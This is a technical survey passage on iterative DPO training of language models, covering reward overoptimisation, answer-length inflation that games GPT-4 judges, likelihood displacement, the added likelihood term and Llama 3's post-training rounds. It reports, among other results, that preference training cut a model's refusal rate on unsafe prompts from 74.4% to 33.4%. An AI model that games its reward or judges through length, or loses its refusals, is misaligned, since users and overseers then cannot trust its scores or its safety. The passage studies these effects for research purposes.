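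Yuan and colleagues had the policy judge its own answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and on 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. The resulting model wrote four answers per prompt and graded each out of five, three times over, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The highest and lowest averages formed a pair. After DPO on these pairs, the new policy took over both jobs. (A DPO policy can also label answers without a grading prompt, through its implicit reward, a variant that *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) includes as a baseline.)

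In this arrangement, the judge's parameters change with every round, but no new information from people enters after the initial fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues found that the judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. These gains are encouraging but small, and the test set had only 541 examples. The answers in it were written by humans, so the test doesn't show whether the judge stayed accurate on the policy's own answers as they changed.

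Of the three, then, only new human comparisons refresh the signal in the sense that matters for overoptimisation. How much is lost without them? Xiong and colleagues have the best evidence. They let UltraRM-13B, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, stand in for people, in the manner of Gao and colleagues' gold model. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model in several ways, with the same total of about 77,000 gold labels:

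| Training | Gold labels on new answers | Gold score | Gold score, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO run | No | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| DPO in stages, with a fixed learned reward model | No | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Three rounds of DPO | Yes | 2.67 | 2.46 |

The staged version approaches a distant target through a series of nearer ones. It samples answers and accepts each one for training with a probability that rises with its reward. If the best answer's reward is 1 above the average and β = 0.1, going straight to the final target would accept about one sample in 22,000, while each of eleven stages would accept about 40%.

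The three rounds beat a single run by 0.52 points, and the version with a fixed reward model, which was given no new labels, achieved 0.44 of that gain. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on suitable answers, and fresh labels add a little. When GPT-4 compared both versions with the single run on 100 prompts, the three rounds did better than the fixed-model version on familiar prompts (65% against 57%, counting ties as half) and about the same on unfamiliar ones. The fixed model's share of the gain may not carry over to human labels, which are probably harder for a reward model to imitate, and Xiong and colleagues call the fixed model a second choice after human feedback.

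### What the rounds gained

Most of the chat results use AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. A length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

Xiong and colleagues scaled up to a 7-billion-parameter model, the supervised version of Zephyr, with UltraRM-13B as a fixed reward model. The length-controlled win rate rose in every round, passing that of a single DPO run in the second and reaching 24.2% in the third.

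Dong and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. They published scores for the end of the three rounds but not for each one:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.2% | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| One DPO run | 22.5% | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Three rounds of DPO | 31.3% | 8.46 | 29.1 |

GPT-4 models act as judges in MT-Bench and Arena-Hard too. The extra 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 are a substantial gain, but the three rounds also drew their answers and labels from different sources than the single run did, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from repetition. Scores on most academic tests changed little from SFT, but the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 74.2 to 80.7, and the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 53.4 to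 60.4. Dong and colleagues report that they could raise the AlpacaEval 2 figure to 44.8%, but with a significant drop on the academic tests. They chose the model with the lower AlpacaEval 2 score after reading its answers to randomly chosen prompts, which suggests caution in relying on one judge's win rate.

Yuan and colleagues did publish scores for each stage. Their "iteration 1" is supervised fine-tuning, so the three iterations contain only two rounds of DPO:

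| Model | AlpacaEval 2, not length-controlled | MT-Bench | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9.9% | 6.78 | 1,092 |
| After one DPO round | 15.4% | 7.01 | 1,552 |
| After two DPO rounds | 20.4% | 7.25 | 2,552 |

The two gains are almost equal, so there is no flattening yet. But the answers became 42% longer and then another 64% longer, and this win rate doesn't correct for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the improvement. They also did a blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts and found the same order. That supports the result, although people can favour longer answers too. Over the two DPO rounds, the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 57.5 to 53.1, and the score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 35.5 to 31.9.

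### Longer answers

Even a single DPO run lengthens answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the trained models' answers were longer on average than both the chosen and the rejected answers in their training data, and a smaller β made them longer still. Repeated rounds can lengthen answers further if the reward model scores longer answers higher, because each round samples from a model that already writes longer answers after the previous round.

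Xiong and colleagues measured average lengths of 161, 243 and 263 over the three rounds of their 3-billion-parameter experiment. Most of the growth came in the second round. A single DPO run on the fixed data ended at 241, so 263 isn't extreme. The effect on scores is clearer in their 7-billion-parameter model, which won 30.5% of comparisons before the correction for length and 24.2% after it.

Dong and colleagues penalized length by subtracting 0.001 from the reward for every character in an answer. Average length on the Arena-Hard prompts fell from 656 to 382. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.3% to 38.1%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 29.1 to 22.1. They suspect that Arena-Hard simply favors longer answers. Some of its prompts may also need long answers, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

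The choice of reward model mattered as much as the penalty. Dong and colleagues repeated the three rounds with UltraRM-13B, whose scores correlated more strongly with length than those of their own reward model (0.19 against 0.06). The answers had an average length of 745, and the length-controlled win rate was 20.7%, lower than the 22.5% reached by a single DPO run on fixed data.

Another remedy changes the DPO loss. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a term to the margin m:

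loss = −log σ(m + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|))

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and α sets the strength. Suppose that the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer and α = 0.01 (an invented value). The added term is 1, so at the first update the weight on the pair drops from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The policy thus learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

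### Fixed and moving reference models

Dong and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy but kept the original SFT model as the reference. They saw no loss of quality compared with restarting from the SFT model every round, and training took half the time. Other developers also updated the reference model between rounds. Snorkel AI did so for a chat model that, according to *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), was trained with three rounds of iterative DPO from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

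These projects differ in too many other ways for their scores to show which reference is better. More recent work gives reasons for caution about building each round on the last. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), the researchers used DPO to plant traits in a model and then ran further cycles of DPO. Two of the traits grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme, when each cycle started from the previous model, but they mostly did not when each cycle started from the initial model.

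*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that when preferences are circular, repeated DPO with on-policy answers and a moving reference can oscillate indefinitely. This happens because each round favours whichever answer beats the current favourite.

### Beyond the third round

In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran five rounds of preference tuning on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model and scored the results on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. Iterative DPO did best after one round and then declined. Their own method, DRIFT, raised the score from 48.7 for the original model to 52.5 in round four, before it fell to 51.2 in round five.

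DRIFT takes its rejected answers from ChatGPT replies that left users dissatisfied, and samples its chosen answers from the current policy. Wang and colleagues argue that in ordinary iterative DPO, both answers come from the same improving policy and grow alike, so the gradient raising the probability of one nearly cancels the gradient lowering the probability of the other. Using a real failure as the rejected answer preserves the contrast, but the method does not check that the new answer is better.

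Their iterative DPO baseline was unusual, however, because no reward model ranked its answers. Instead, the policy generated the chosen answer with the user's complaint and an instruction to improve, and the rejected answer without either. This version scored highest after its first round, at 46.3, which was already below the original model's score. Without those hints, the baseline scored 49.4 after one round and 49.7 after two, so the decline disappeared over those two rounds.

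Wang and colleagues also ran the more familiar version, in which a reward model ranks two answers to the same prompt. The trained model scored 48.8 and then 48.5, close to the original model's score. Average answer length fell from 4,275 to 3,889 and then 3,709, so length growth isn't inevitable either. This procedure was weaker than Dong and colleagues' best-against-worst selection because it used only two answers per prompt.

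In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the length-controlled win rate of iterative DPO also peaked early, at 28.7 in round two, then fell to 23.4 in round three. Using a reference model merged from earlier rounds' checkpoints avoided the drop. None of these experiments added new human comparisons between rounds, so they don't show whether a freshly trained reward model would have delayed the peak.

A plateau can also mean that the policy has learned most of what it can from its own samples. *ImProver 2* (2026) uses a related method, with an added likelihood term, to rewrite formal mathematical proofs. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds. The score for a proof's dependencies peaked in round two, and the scores for length and modularity peaked in round three, so the researchers kept a different checkpoint for each goal. They attribute the later plateau to saturation, meaning that the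 policy had already learned the most common and useful rewrites and the new pairs contained narrower or noisier ones.

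## 2024 to 2026: falling likelihood of preferred answers and the added likelihood term

During 2024, several groups found that DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen answers, an effect called likelihood displacement. This matters more in repeated rounds than in a single run, because good answers that become rare in one round are also rare among the samples for the next. The groups offered different explanations and remedies. One remedy, which Meta used for Llama 3, adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss.

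### Where the lost probability goes

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, illustrate the problem with a model that can give only three answers. A has a true quality of 1, B of 0.5 and C of 0. The reference model gives A and B 45% each and C 10%, and the only training pair prefers A to B. The table adds three invented policies, P, Q and R, with β = 0.1:

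| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.693 | 0.68 |
| P | 30% | 5% | 65% | 0.608 | 0.33 |
| Q | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 0.489 | 0.10 |
| R | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.559 | 0.93 |

Policy Q gives the worst answer, C, nine times out of ten, yet its DPO loss is lower than that of policy R, which nearly always gives the best answer, A. The loss here is log(1 + (π(B)/π(A))^β), where B is the rejected answer. For any fixed, nonzero π(A), the loss approaches zero as π(B) does, and π(C) doesn't appear in it.

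In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point to the logarithm as one reason the rejected answer tends to dominate training. Under policy R, the preferred answer A has a probability of 90% and the rejected answer B has a probability of 5%. Cutting B's probability to 0.1% raises the margin as much as multiplying A's by 50 would, but A's can rise only to 100%.

That ceiling can't fully explain the fall for long answers. An answer of several hundred tokens starts with a tiny probability, so it has plenty of room to rise. Its probability can still fall because training that lowers the rejected answer's probability also shifts the chosen answer's.

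### Similar answers, opposite meanings

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They measure it by the average log-probability of the chosen answers in a dataset. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiment uses one prompt and answers of one token. Each prompt contains a statement, and the model replies whether it agrees. The researchers fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single randomly selected prompt. The probabilities below show the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

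| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable gains with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

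When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability lost by the chosen token went largely to harmless variants of it, such as "yes" in lower case. When they had similar meanings, some of the lost probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. For example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to reply "Yes".

Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the interaction of many training examples or tokens, or the initial round of SFT. This experiment used only one training example with one-token answers, and Razin and colleagues got similar results without the SFT step. Displacement doesn't require those factors, though they may make it worse.

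Their explanation starts from the last step of a language model's computation. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and also has a vector for each token in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The scores determine the tokens' probabilities. When the chosen and rejected answers are each a single token, a DPO update moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

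Suppose that the vectors for "No" and "Never" differ in only one coordinate, which is 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes" (these values are invented). Subtracting the "Never" value from the "No" value gives −1, so the update lowers the hidden vector's value in that coordinate. Lowering it by one unit changes the score of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +2. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", which lowers the loss. But if the three tokens started with probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, "No" falls to 13%, "Never" falls to 0.3% and "Yes" rises to 86%.

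The two similar tokens share most of their meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other removes the shared part, and the remainder can point towards something unrelated or opposite. Razin and colleagues' full analysis also lets the token vectors change, and it simplifies by treating each hidden vector as if training could adjust it freely.

For longer answers, they derive a score for how strongly a pair pushes its own chosen answer down. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden vectors that the model uses to predict the chosen answer's tokens, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

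CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

If H⁺ is (3, 0) and H⁻ is (4, 1), the score is 12 − 9 = 3. If H⁻ is (1, 4), the score is 3 − 9 = −6. A higher score means more similar answers and more displacement. In two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other measures of similarity, based on hidden vectors or on shared tokens, did not.

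Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such prompts, instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because training moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

Pairs of two refusals are a likely cause of the falling likelihood of preferred answers. If a model refuses 74% of unsafe prompts and both answers in each pair are its own samples, at least 55% of the pairs for those prompts will contain two refusals. Choosing the more polite refusal over the blunter one resembles choosing "No" over "Never".

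Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss. This filter could be especially useful in later rounds if Wang and colleagues are right that answers sampled from the same improving policy become more alike. But it also leaves less training data, and it may remove pairs that capture subtle distinctions annotators were asked to make.

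### Penalising the fall

Other researchers changed the loss and kept the data. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, proposed DPO-Positive, which penalises the policy whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In the form that Cho and colleagues give, with λ for the strength of the penalty, the loss is

−log σ(m − λ · max(0, −β [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁺ | x)]))

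In the sky example, outcomes A and B both had a margin of 0.05 and a DPO loss of 0.668, but in outcome B the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 0.50. With λ = 5 (an invented value), the penalty in outcome B is 5 × 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.25. Subtracting it from the margin gives −0.20 and raises the loss to 0.798, above the 0.693 before the update. Outcome A has no penalty because its chosen answer became more likely.

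The penalty discourages displacement but does not rule it out, because a large enough fall in the rejected answer's probability can still outweigh it. If the chosen answer's probability halves, then with λ = 5 the loss still improves once the rejected answer's probability has fallen by a factor of more than 64 (2⁶). Cho and colleagues therefore argue that DPO-Positive keeps DPO's basic weakness.

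### The likelihood term in repeated rounds

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used a constant upward push on the chosen answer instead:

loss = −log σ(m) − α · log π(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺|

The second part is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, averaged over its |y⁺| tokens and weighted by α. They tried four values each of α and β in the first round of training and chose α = 1 and β = 0.1.

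Training started from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each preference pair combined a solution with the right final answer (chosen) and one with a wrong final answer (rejected), giving 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. Each round continued from the previous round's model, used it as the reference model and trained only on the new pairs. The procedure was much the same for ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MATH (competition problems).

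| Accuracy | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Round 1 | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% | not run | not run |

The labels came from an answer key, so there was no reward model to become outdated, but the gains still shrank, partly because the prompts stayed the same and wrong answers became scarce. For ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, because for many questions the model no longer gave any wrong answers.

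Part of the improvement seems to come from sampling again with the updated policy. One round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8% on GSM8K, compared with 78.0% for two ordinary rounds. This comparison may be slightly unfair to the single round, because training normally stopped after at most 5,000 steps of 16 pairs. If that limit applied here, the model trained on at most 80,000 of at least 110,000 pairs.

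Pang and colleagues also trained on the first round's data with and without each part of the loss:

| Training on the first round's pairs | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on chosen answers | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on chosen answers, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with likelihood term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

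Adding the likelihood term to DPO raised its GSM8K score by 11.3 points, far too much to be chance, and the combined loss beat SFT by 7.9 points. Running SFT before DPO did not have the same effect, so the term has to be present during DPO training.

The results on the other two tests are less clear. On ARC, which has 1,172 test questions, the combined loss beat SFT followed by DPO by 1.3 points, about the size of the sampling error. On MATH, it beat SFT alone by only 0.9 points, so nearly all of the improvement there could have come from imitating correct solutions rather than from the preference part of the loss.

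The log-probabilities help explain the GSM8K result. Plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely during training, especially when the model had first been trained on them with SFT. Plain SFT made the chosen solutions more likely, but also the rejected ones, which resemble them. Only the combined loss made the chosen solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

On MATH, however, plain DPO left the chosen solutions' log-probabilities almost unchanged, and accuracy still did not improve, so displacement can't explain all of the likelihood term's effect. Pang and colleagues also do not establish whether the term is needed when the answers come from other models, or on tasks without a clear correct answer.

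### SFT as protection against a wrong reward

Liu and colleagues arrived at nearly the same loss from theory. They start from the fact that a limited set of comparisons is compatible with many different reward models, which agree about the answers in the data and disagree about others. Their policy must do well under the least favourable of these reward models:

maximise over π the minimum over r of η · average of [r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)] + L(r)

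Here y is an answer from the policy, y₀ is an answer from a baseline distribution, L(r) is the reward model's loss on the preference pairs, and η is the weight on the first part. The baseline is needed because comparisons give information only about differences between rewards.

The minimum over r favors reward functions that give the policy's answers low scores. If the data covers those answers well, lowering their reward contradicts the comparisons and increases L(r). If the policy moves to an answer like C in the three-answer example, that answer's reward can be lowered without increasing L(r). The objective therefore favors policies that stay with answers the data supports.

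The next step is to swap the maximum and the minimum. For a given r, the best policy is then the rescaled reference model from the derivation of DPO, and it achieves an average of β log Z(x) before subtracting the baseline. What remains is to minimise

η · average of [β log Z(x) − r(x, y₀)] + L(r)

Substituting r(x, y₀) = β log(π(y₀ | x)/π₀(y₀ | x)) + β log Z(x) cancels the Z(x) terms. L(r) becomes the DPO loss, and apart from a constant, the total is

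DPO loss + ηβ · average of [−log π(y₀ | x)]

If the chosen answers serve as the baseline, the second part is the SFT loss on those answers. This loss has a different effect from the KL penalty built into DPO. Liu and colleagues point out that β, the penalty's coefficient, changes the size of the update from each pair, while the added loss also changes the update's direction.

For the three-answer example, adding 0.2 times the negative log-likelihood of A gives losses of 0.853 for the reference model, 0.848 for P, 0.950 for Q and 0.580 for R. Policy R, which nearly always gives the best answer, now has the lowest loss, and policy Q has the highest.

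The proof needs several assumptions:

- The true reward follows the Bradley–Terry model, belongs to the set of reward models under consideration, and lies between 0 and some maximum R.
- The preference data covers the answers of the policy that serves as the standard of comparison. It need not cover all possible answers.
- Swapping the maximum and the minimum requires the set of reward models to be compact and the objective to behave like a convex function on it. Linear reward models can meet this condition, but it is less clear that a large neural network does.

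Under these assumptions, the bound on the learned policy's shortfall against the comparison policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs. However, the bound also contains the very large factor (1 + exp(R))². With R = 5 and 60,000 pairs, it allows a shortfall of more than 50, although no shortfall can exceed 5. The theorem therefore gives a good reason for adding the term, but no useful estimate of how much it will help. It also requires η and β to shrink as the dataset grows, whereas developers generally choose fixed values by experiment.

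In those experiments, the gains on chat were modest. Liu and colleagues retrained two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models with and without the SFT term. GPT-4 preferred the version with the term in 56% of comparisons for the first model and 54% for the second. Each figure is based on only 150 prompts, so the sampling error is about 4 points. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the first model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the second.

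Mathematics again showed a larger effect, with GSM8K accuracy rising from 45.3% to 49.9%. This is possibly because displacement is more often harmless in chat, where many other answers are about as good as the chosen one, than in mathematics, where most answers similar to a correct proof or calculation are wrong.

### How hard the term pushes

Whether the likelihood term is a gentle correction or the main training signal depends on a detail that is easy to miss: some researchers add up the log-probabilities of all tokens, and others average them. The gradient of the combined loss pushes the chosen answer's total log-probability up with weight

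β · σ(−m) + c

where c is α for the summed term and α/|y⁺| for the averaged one. The rejected answer still gets a downward push of β · σ(−m). Take β = 0.1, α = 0.2 and an answer of 284 tokens:

| Margin | Weight from DPO | Weight from averaged term | Weight from summed term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0007 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.0047 | 0.0007 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.2 |

With averaging, the DPO push starts about 70 times stronger than the likelihood term, which overtakes it only at a margin of nearly 5. With summing, the likelihood term is four times stronger from the first step. The averaged term also affects each token less in a long answer than in a short one. Both forms normally cover every token of the chosen answer, including any formatting tokens that the developer leaves out of the preference loss.

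A weight as small as 0.0007 can matter because the two DPO pushes largely cancel when the answers are similar. Suppose that pushing up the chosen answer raises its log-probability by 1.00, while pushing down the rejected answer lowers the chosen one by 1.01, for a net change of −0.01. A likelihood term 1.4% as strong as the upward push adds 0.014, which turns the fall into a rise of 0.004.

Cho and colleagues criticise the added likelihood term as either too weak to help or so strong that it dominates. They note that at the common settings of β = 0.1 and α = 1, it pushes on the chosen answer at least ten times as hard as DPO does. That is correct for the loss in their paper, which sums the term over the answer's tokens. Pang and colleagues used the same settings but averaged the term over the tokens, so for a 284-token answer, the DPO push was 14 times as strong as the term's at the start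 of training.

In some papers, it is unclear whether the likelihood term is summed or averaged over tokens. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, write it as a sum, but report that when weighted by a coefficient of 0.5 it was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.693, so the unweighted term must have been about 1.4. That is normal for a per-token average and much too small for a sum over hundreds of tokens, so they almost certainly averaged.

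The next table converts the settings to a common scale, again for an answer of 284 tokens:

| Work | Form | Coefficient | β | Likelihood weight | DPO weight at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Averaged | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0035 | 0.05 |
| Liu and colleagues, first chat model | Summed | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Liu and colleagues, mathematics and coding | Averaged | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0007 | 0.25 |
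| Cho and colleagues, analysis | Summed | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Yuan, Yu and colleagues, best setting | Probably averaged | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

(For the first chat model, the coefficient is the product of η = 0.005 and β, as in the formula. For the last row, β is the value from the researchers' direct comparison of DPO with their own method.)

In all the settings with reported gains, the likelihood term started out much weaker than DPO. Cho and colleagues also mapped the combined loss for a pair whose chosen and rejected answers start with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. With coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1, the map looked much like the one for plain DPO. A coefficient of 1 worked well, and 10 pulled the policy far from the reference model. For answers of more than 100 tokens, an averaged term with α = 1 corresponds to a coefficient below 0.01 on this scale. Judging by the map, such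 a term would fail, yet Pang and colleagues found a large gain with it. The map assumes that training can move the two probabilities independently, so it leaves out the near-cancellation that lets a weak term matter.

The concern about long training is harder to dismiss. The DPO term's weight shrinks as the margin grows, but the likelihood term's weight stays constant. After enough training, the policy mainly imitates the chosen answers. It may then overfit, and nothing keeps it close to the reference model. Averaging delays this but doesn't prevent it.

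### Limiting the rejected answer's influence

Cho and colleagues' alternative, Bounded-DPO, adds no second loss. It replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities:

π_mix(y⁻ | x) = λ π(y⁻ | x) + (1 − λ) π₀(y⁻ | x), with λ between 0 and 1

Write ρ for the rejected answer's probability relative to its starting value, so that ρ = 1 at the start and ρ = 0 if the answer has vanished. The margin becomes

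β [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁺ | x) − log(λρ + 1 − λ)]

In ordinary DPO, the last term would be log ρ, which could raise the margin without limit. Here it can add at most −β log(1 − λ), which is 0.069 for β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. Any further increase in the margin has to come from the chosen answer.

The downward push on the rejected answer also weakens relative to the upward push on the chosen one. With λ = 0.5, it starts at half the strength of the upward push and falls to 9% of it by the time the rejected answer has lost 90% of its probability.

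As a result, if the loss never rises above its starting value, the margin never becomes negative, and the chosen answer keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability. With λ = 0.5, it can lose no more than half. Cho and colleagues prove this guarantee for a dataset with a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one of them rises, so the guarantee does not apply to each chosen answer.

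In the reported results, Bounded-DPO outperformed DPO, DPO-Positive and DPO with an added likelihood term. *DPO-Shift*, a 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues, presents another method that changes how much the rejected answer counts. Methods of this kind leave the training pairs unchanged, so a pair of nearly identical refusals remains in the data, with a weaker downward push on the rejected one.

### How large the coefficient should be

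The 2026 sweep by Yuan, Yu and colleagues tested coefficients of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on a model trained from Llama 3 8B. They stopped at 0.5 because they wanted the SFT loss to regularise training and not to dominate it. The best result on AlpacaEval 2 came at 0.03:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Chosen answer more likely than rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
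| DPO with likelihood term, coefficient 0.03 | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| Hybrid-DPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The gain over DPO is 1.8 points on one measure and zero on another. With 805 prompts, sampling error is about 1.5 points, and picking the best of five settings on the same benchmark inflates the winning score. The paper's own method, Hybrid-DPO, leaves out the likelihood term and changes how the loss uses the reference model. When the reference model assigns the rejected answer a higher likelihood, Hybrid-DPO treats the two answers as equally likely under that model, so training keeps adjusting the policy until it ranks the pair correctly.

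The best value of 0.03 is far below the α = 1 that Pang and colleagues chose, but β also differed, and the strength of the likelihood term relative to DPO depends on the coefficient divided by β. That ratio is 10 for Pang and colleagues and 3 for Yuan, Yu and colleagues, if the latter also used β = 0.01 in this run. The coefficients therefore differ 33-fold but the relative strengths only about threefold, and the tasks were different enough to account for that. A developer who copies a coefficient without also copying β and the choice between summing and averaging may get a very different loss.

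Sometimes the best coefficient may be zero, because DPO on fresh samples already acts like SFT on the chosen answers. Suppose that both answers in every pair are independent samples from the policy as it stands at the start of the round. Averaged over a policy's own samples, ∇ log π(y | x) is zero, since probabilities must add up to one and no change can raise all of them. The chosen and rejected answers taken together are such samples, so their average gradients are equal and opposite. At a margin of 0, the average DPO gradient is therefore

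−(β/2) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)] = −β · ∇ log π(y⁺ | x)

which is β times the SFT gradient. On average, the first update then makes the chosen answers more likely, with no added term.

This equality holds exactly only for the first update and with unlimited samples. Later updates move the policy away from the model that generated the pairs, and if a different model generated them, the equality fails from the start. In Pang and colleagues' runs, the chosen solutions lost more probability when SFT had changed the model before DPO began, which fits this pattern. But they also lost some when DPO started from the model that had generated most of them, so sampling new pairs each round can reduce displacement without preventing it.

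The likelihood term can also reduce accuracy. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports three rounds of training on mathematics problems with a multi-turn version of DPO. The researchers added the term because they, too, had reason to think that falling likelihoods damage reasoning, but accuracy went down. The equality above can't fully explain this result, because some of the answers did not come from the current policy. The result shows that Pang and colleagues' large gain on GSM8K doesn't carry over to all other mathematical training, so a developer has to test the term on the task at hand.

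## July 2024: the six rounds of Llama 3

In July 2024, Meta released the Llama 3.1 chat models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Their training combined rejection sampling, SFT and DPO with a likelihood term. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which calls these models Llama 3, describes the procedure mainly for the largest one. Meta ran six rounds of this training, collecting new comparisons and SFT data in each.

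The number of rounds may have had more to do with logistics than theory. Lambert suggests in his newsletter Interconnects that developers work in rounds mainly because annotation companies deliver comparisons in batches, and because several small training runs let developers see early whether a project is on track.

### Collecting the comparisons

After each round, Meta deployed several models for annotation. Annotators held conversations with them and, at each turn, compared answers from two different models. The models differed in their training data and methods, and some were stronger in particular subjects. Two answers from one model often share the same mistakes, so pairing different models gives annotators more varied answers to compare. The drawback is that at most one answer in each pair can come from the model closest to the next policy.

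Some of these models were specialists. Meta made a code expert by copying the main model partway through pre-training and training the copy on a trillion more tokens, over 85% of them code. A multilingual expert, made in a similar way, supplied answers in other languages until the main model's pre-training was complete, so Meta was collecting comparisons before it had a finished base model.

Annotators rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the rejected one. They could then improve the chosen answer by editing it or by telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore have three answers, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected.

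People mostly contributed judgments to Llama 3's post-training, not written answers. Thomas Scialom, who led the post-training, told the podcast Latent Space that it used basically no human-written answers. That is slightly too strong, since Meta lists small amounts of human-curated SFT data and annotators wrote some of the edits themselves.

As the models improved, Meta made the prompts harder and aimed them at areas where the models still did badly. Otherwise, informative pairs would have become scarce, as they did for Pang and colleagues, who reused the same questions every round.

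### Which data goes where

The three training stages use different data and start from different models:

| | Reward model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pre-trained model | Pre-trained model | This round's SFT model |
| Main data | All comparisons so far | Best sampled answers, synthetic data | Latest comparisons |
| Learning rate | Not published | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Training steps | Not published | 8,500 to 9,000 | Fewer than SFT |

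The reward model has to score answers to every kind of prompt, so it benefits from as many comparisons as possible. A judgment from round one that one answer is better than another is still valid in round six, even if no current model would write either answer.

For DPO, Meta preferred recent batches because their answers are closer to the current policy's. The likelihood term makes old pairs even riskier because it trains the policy to imitate the chosen answer, and an answer chosen in an early round may be worse than what the policy now writes.

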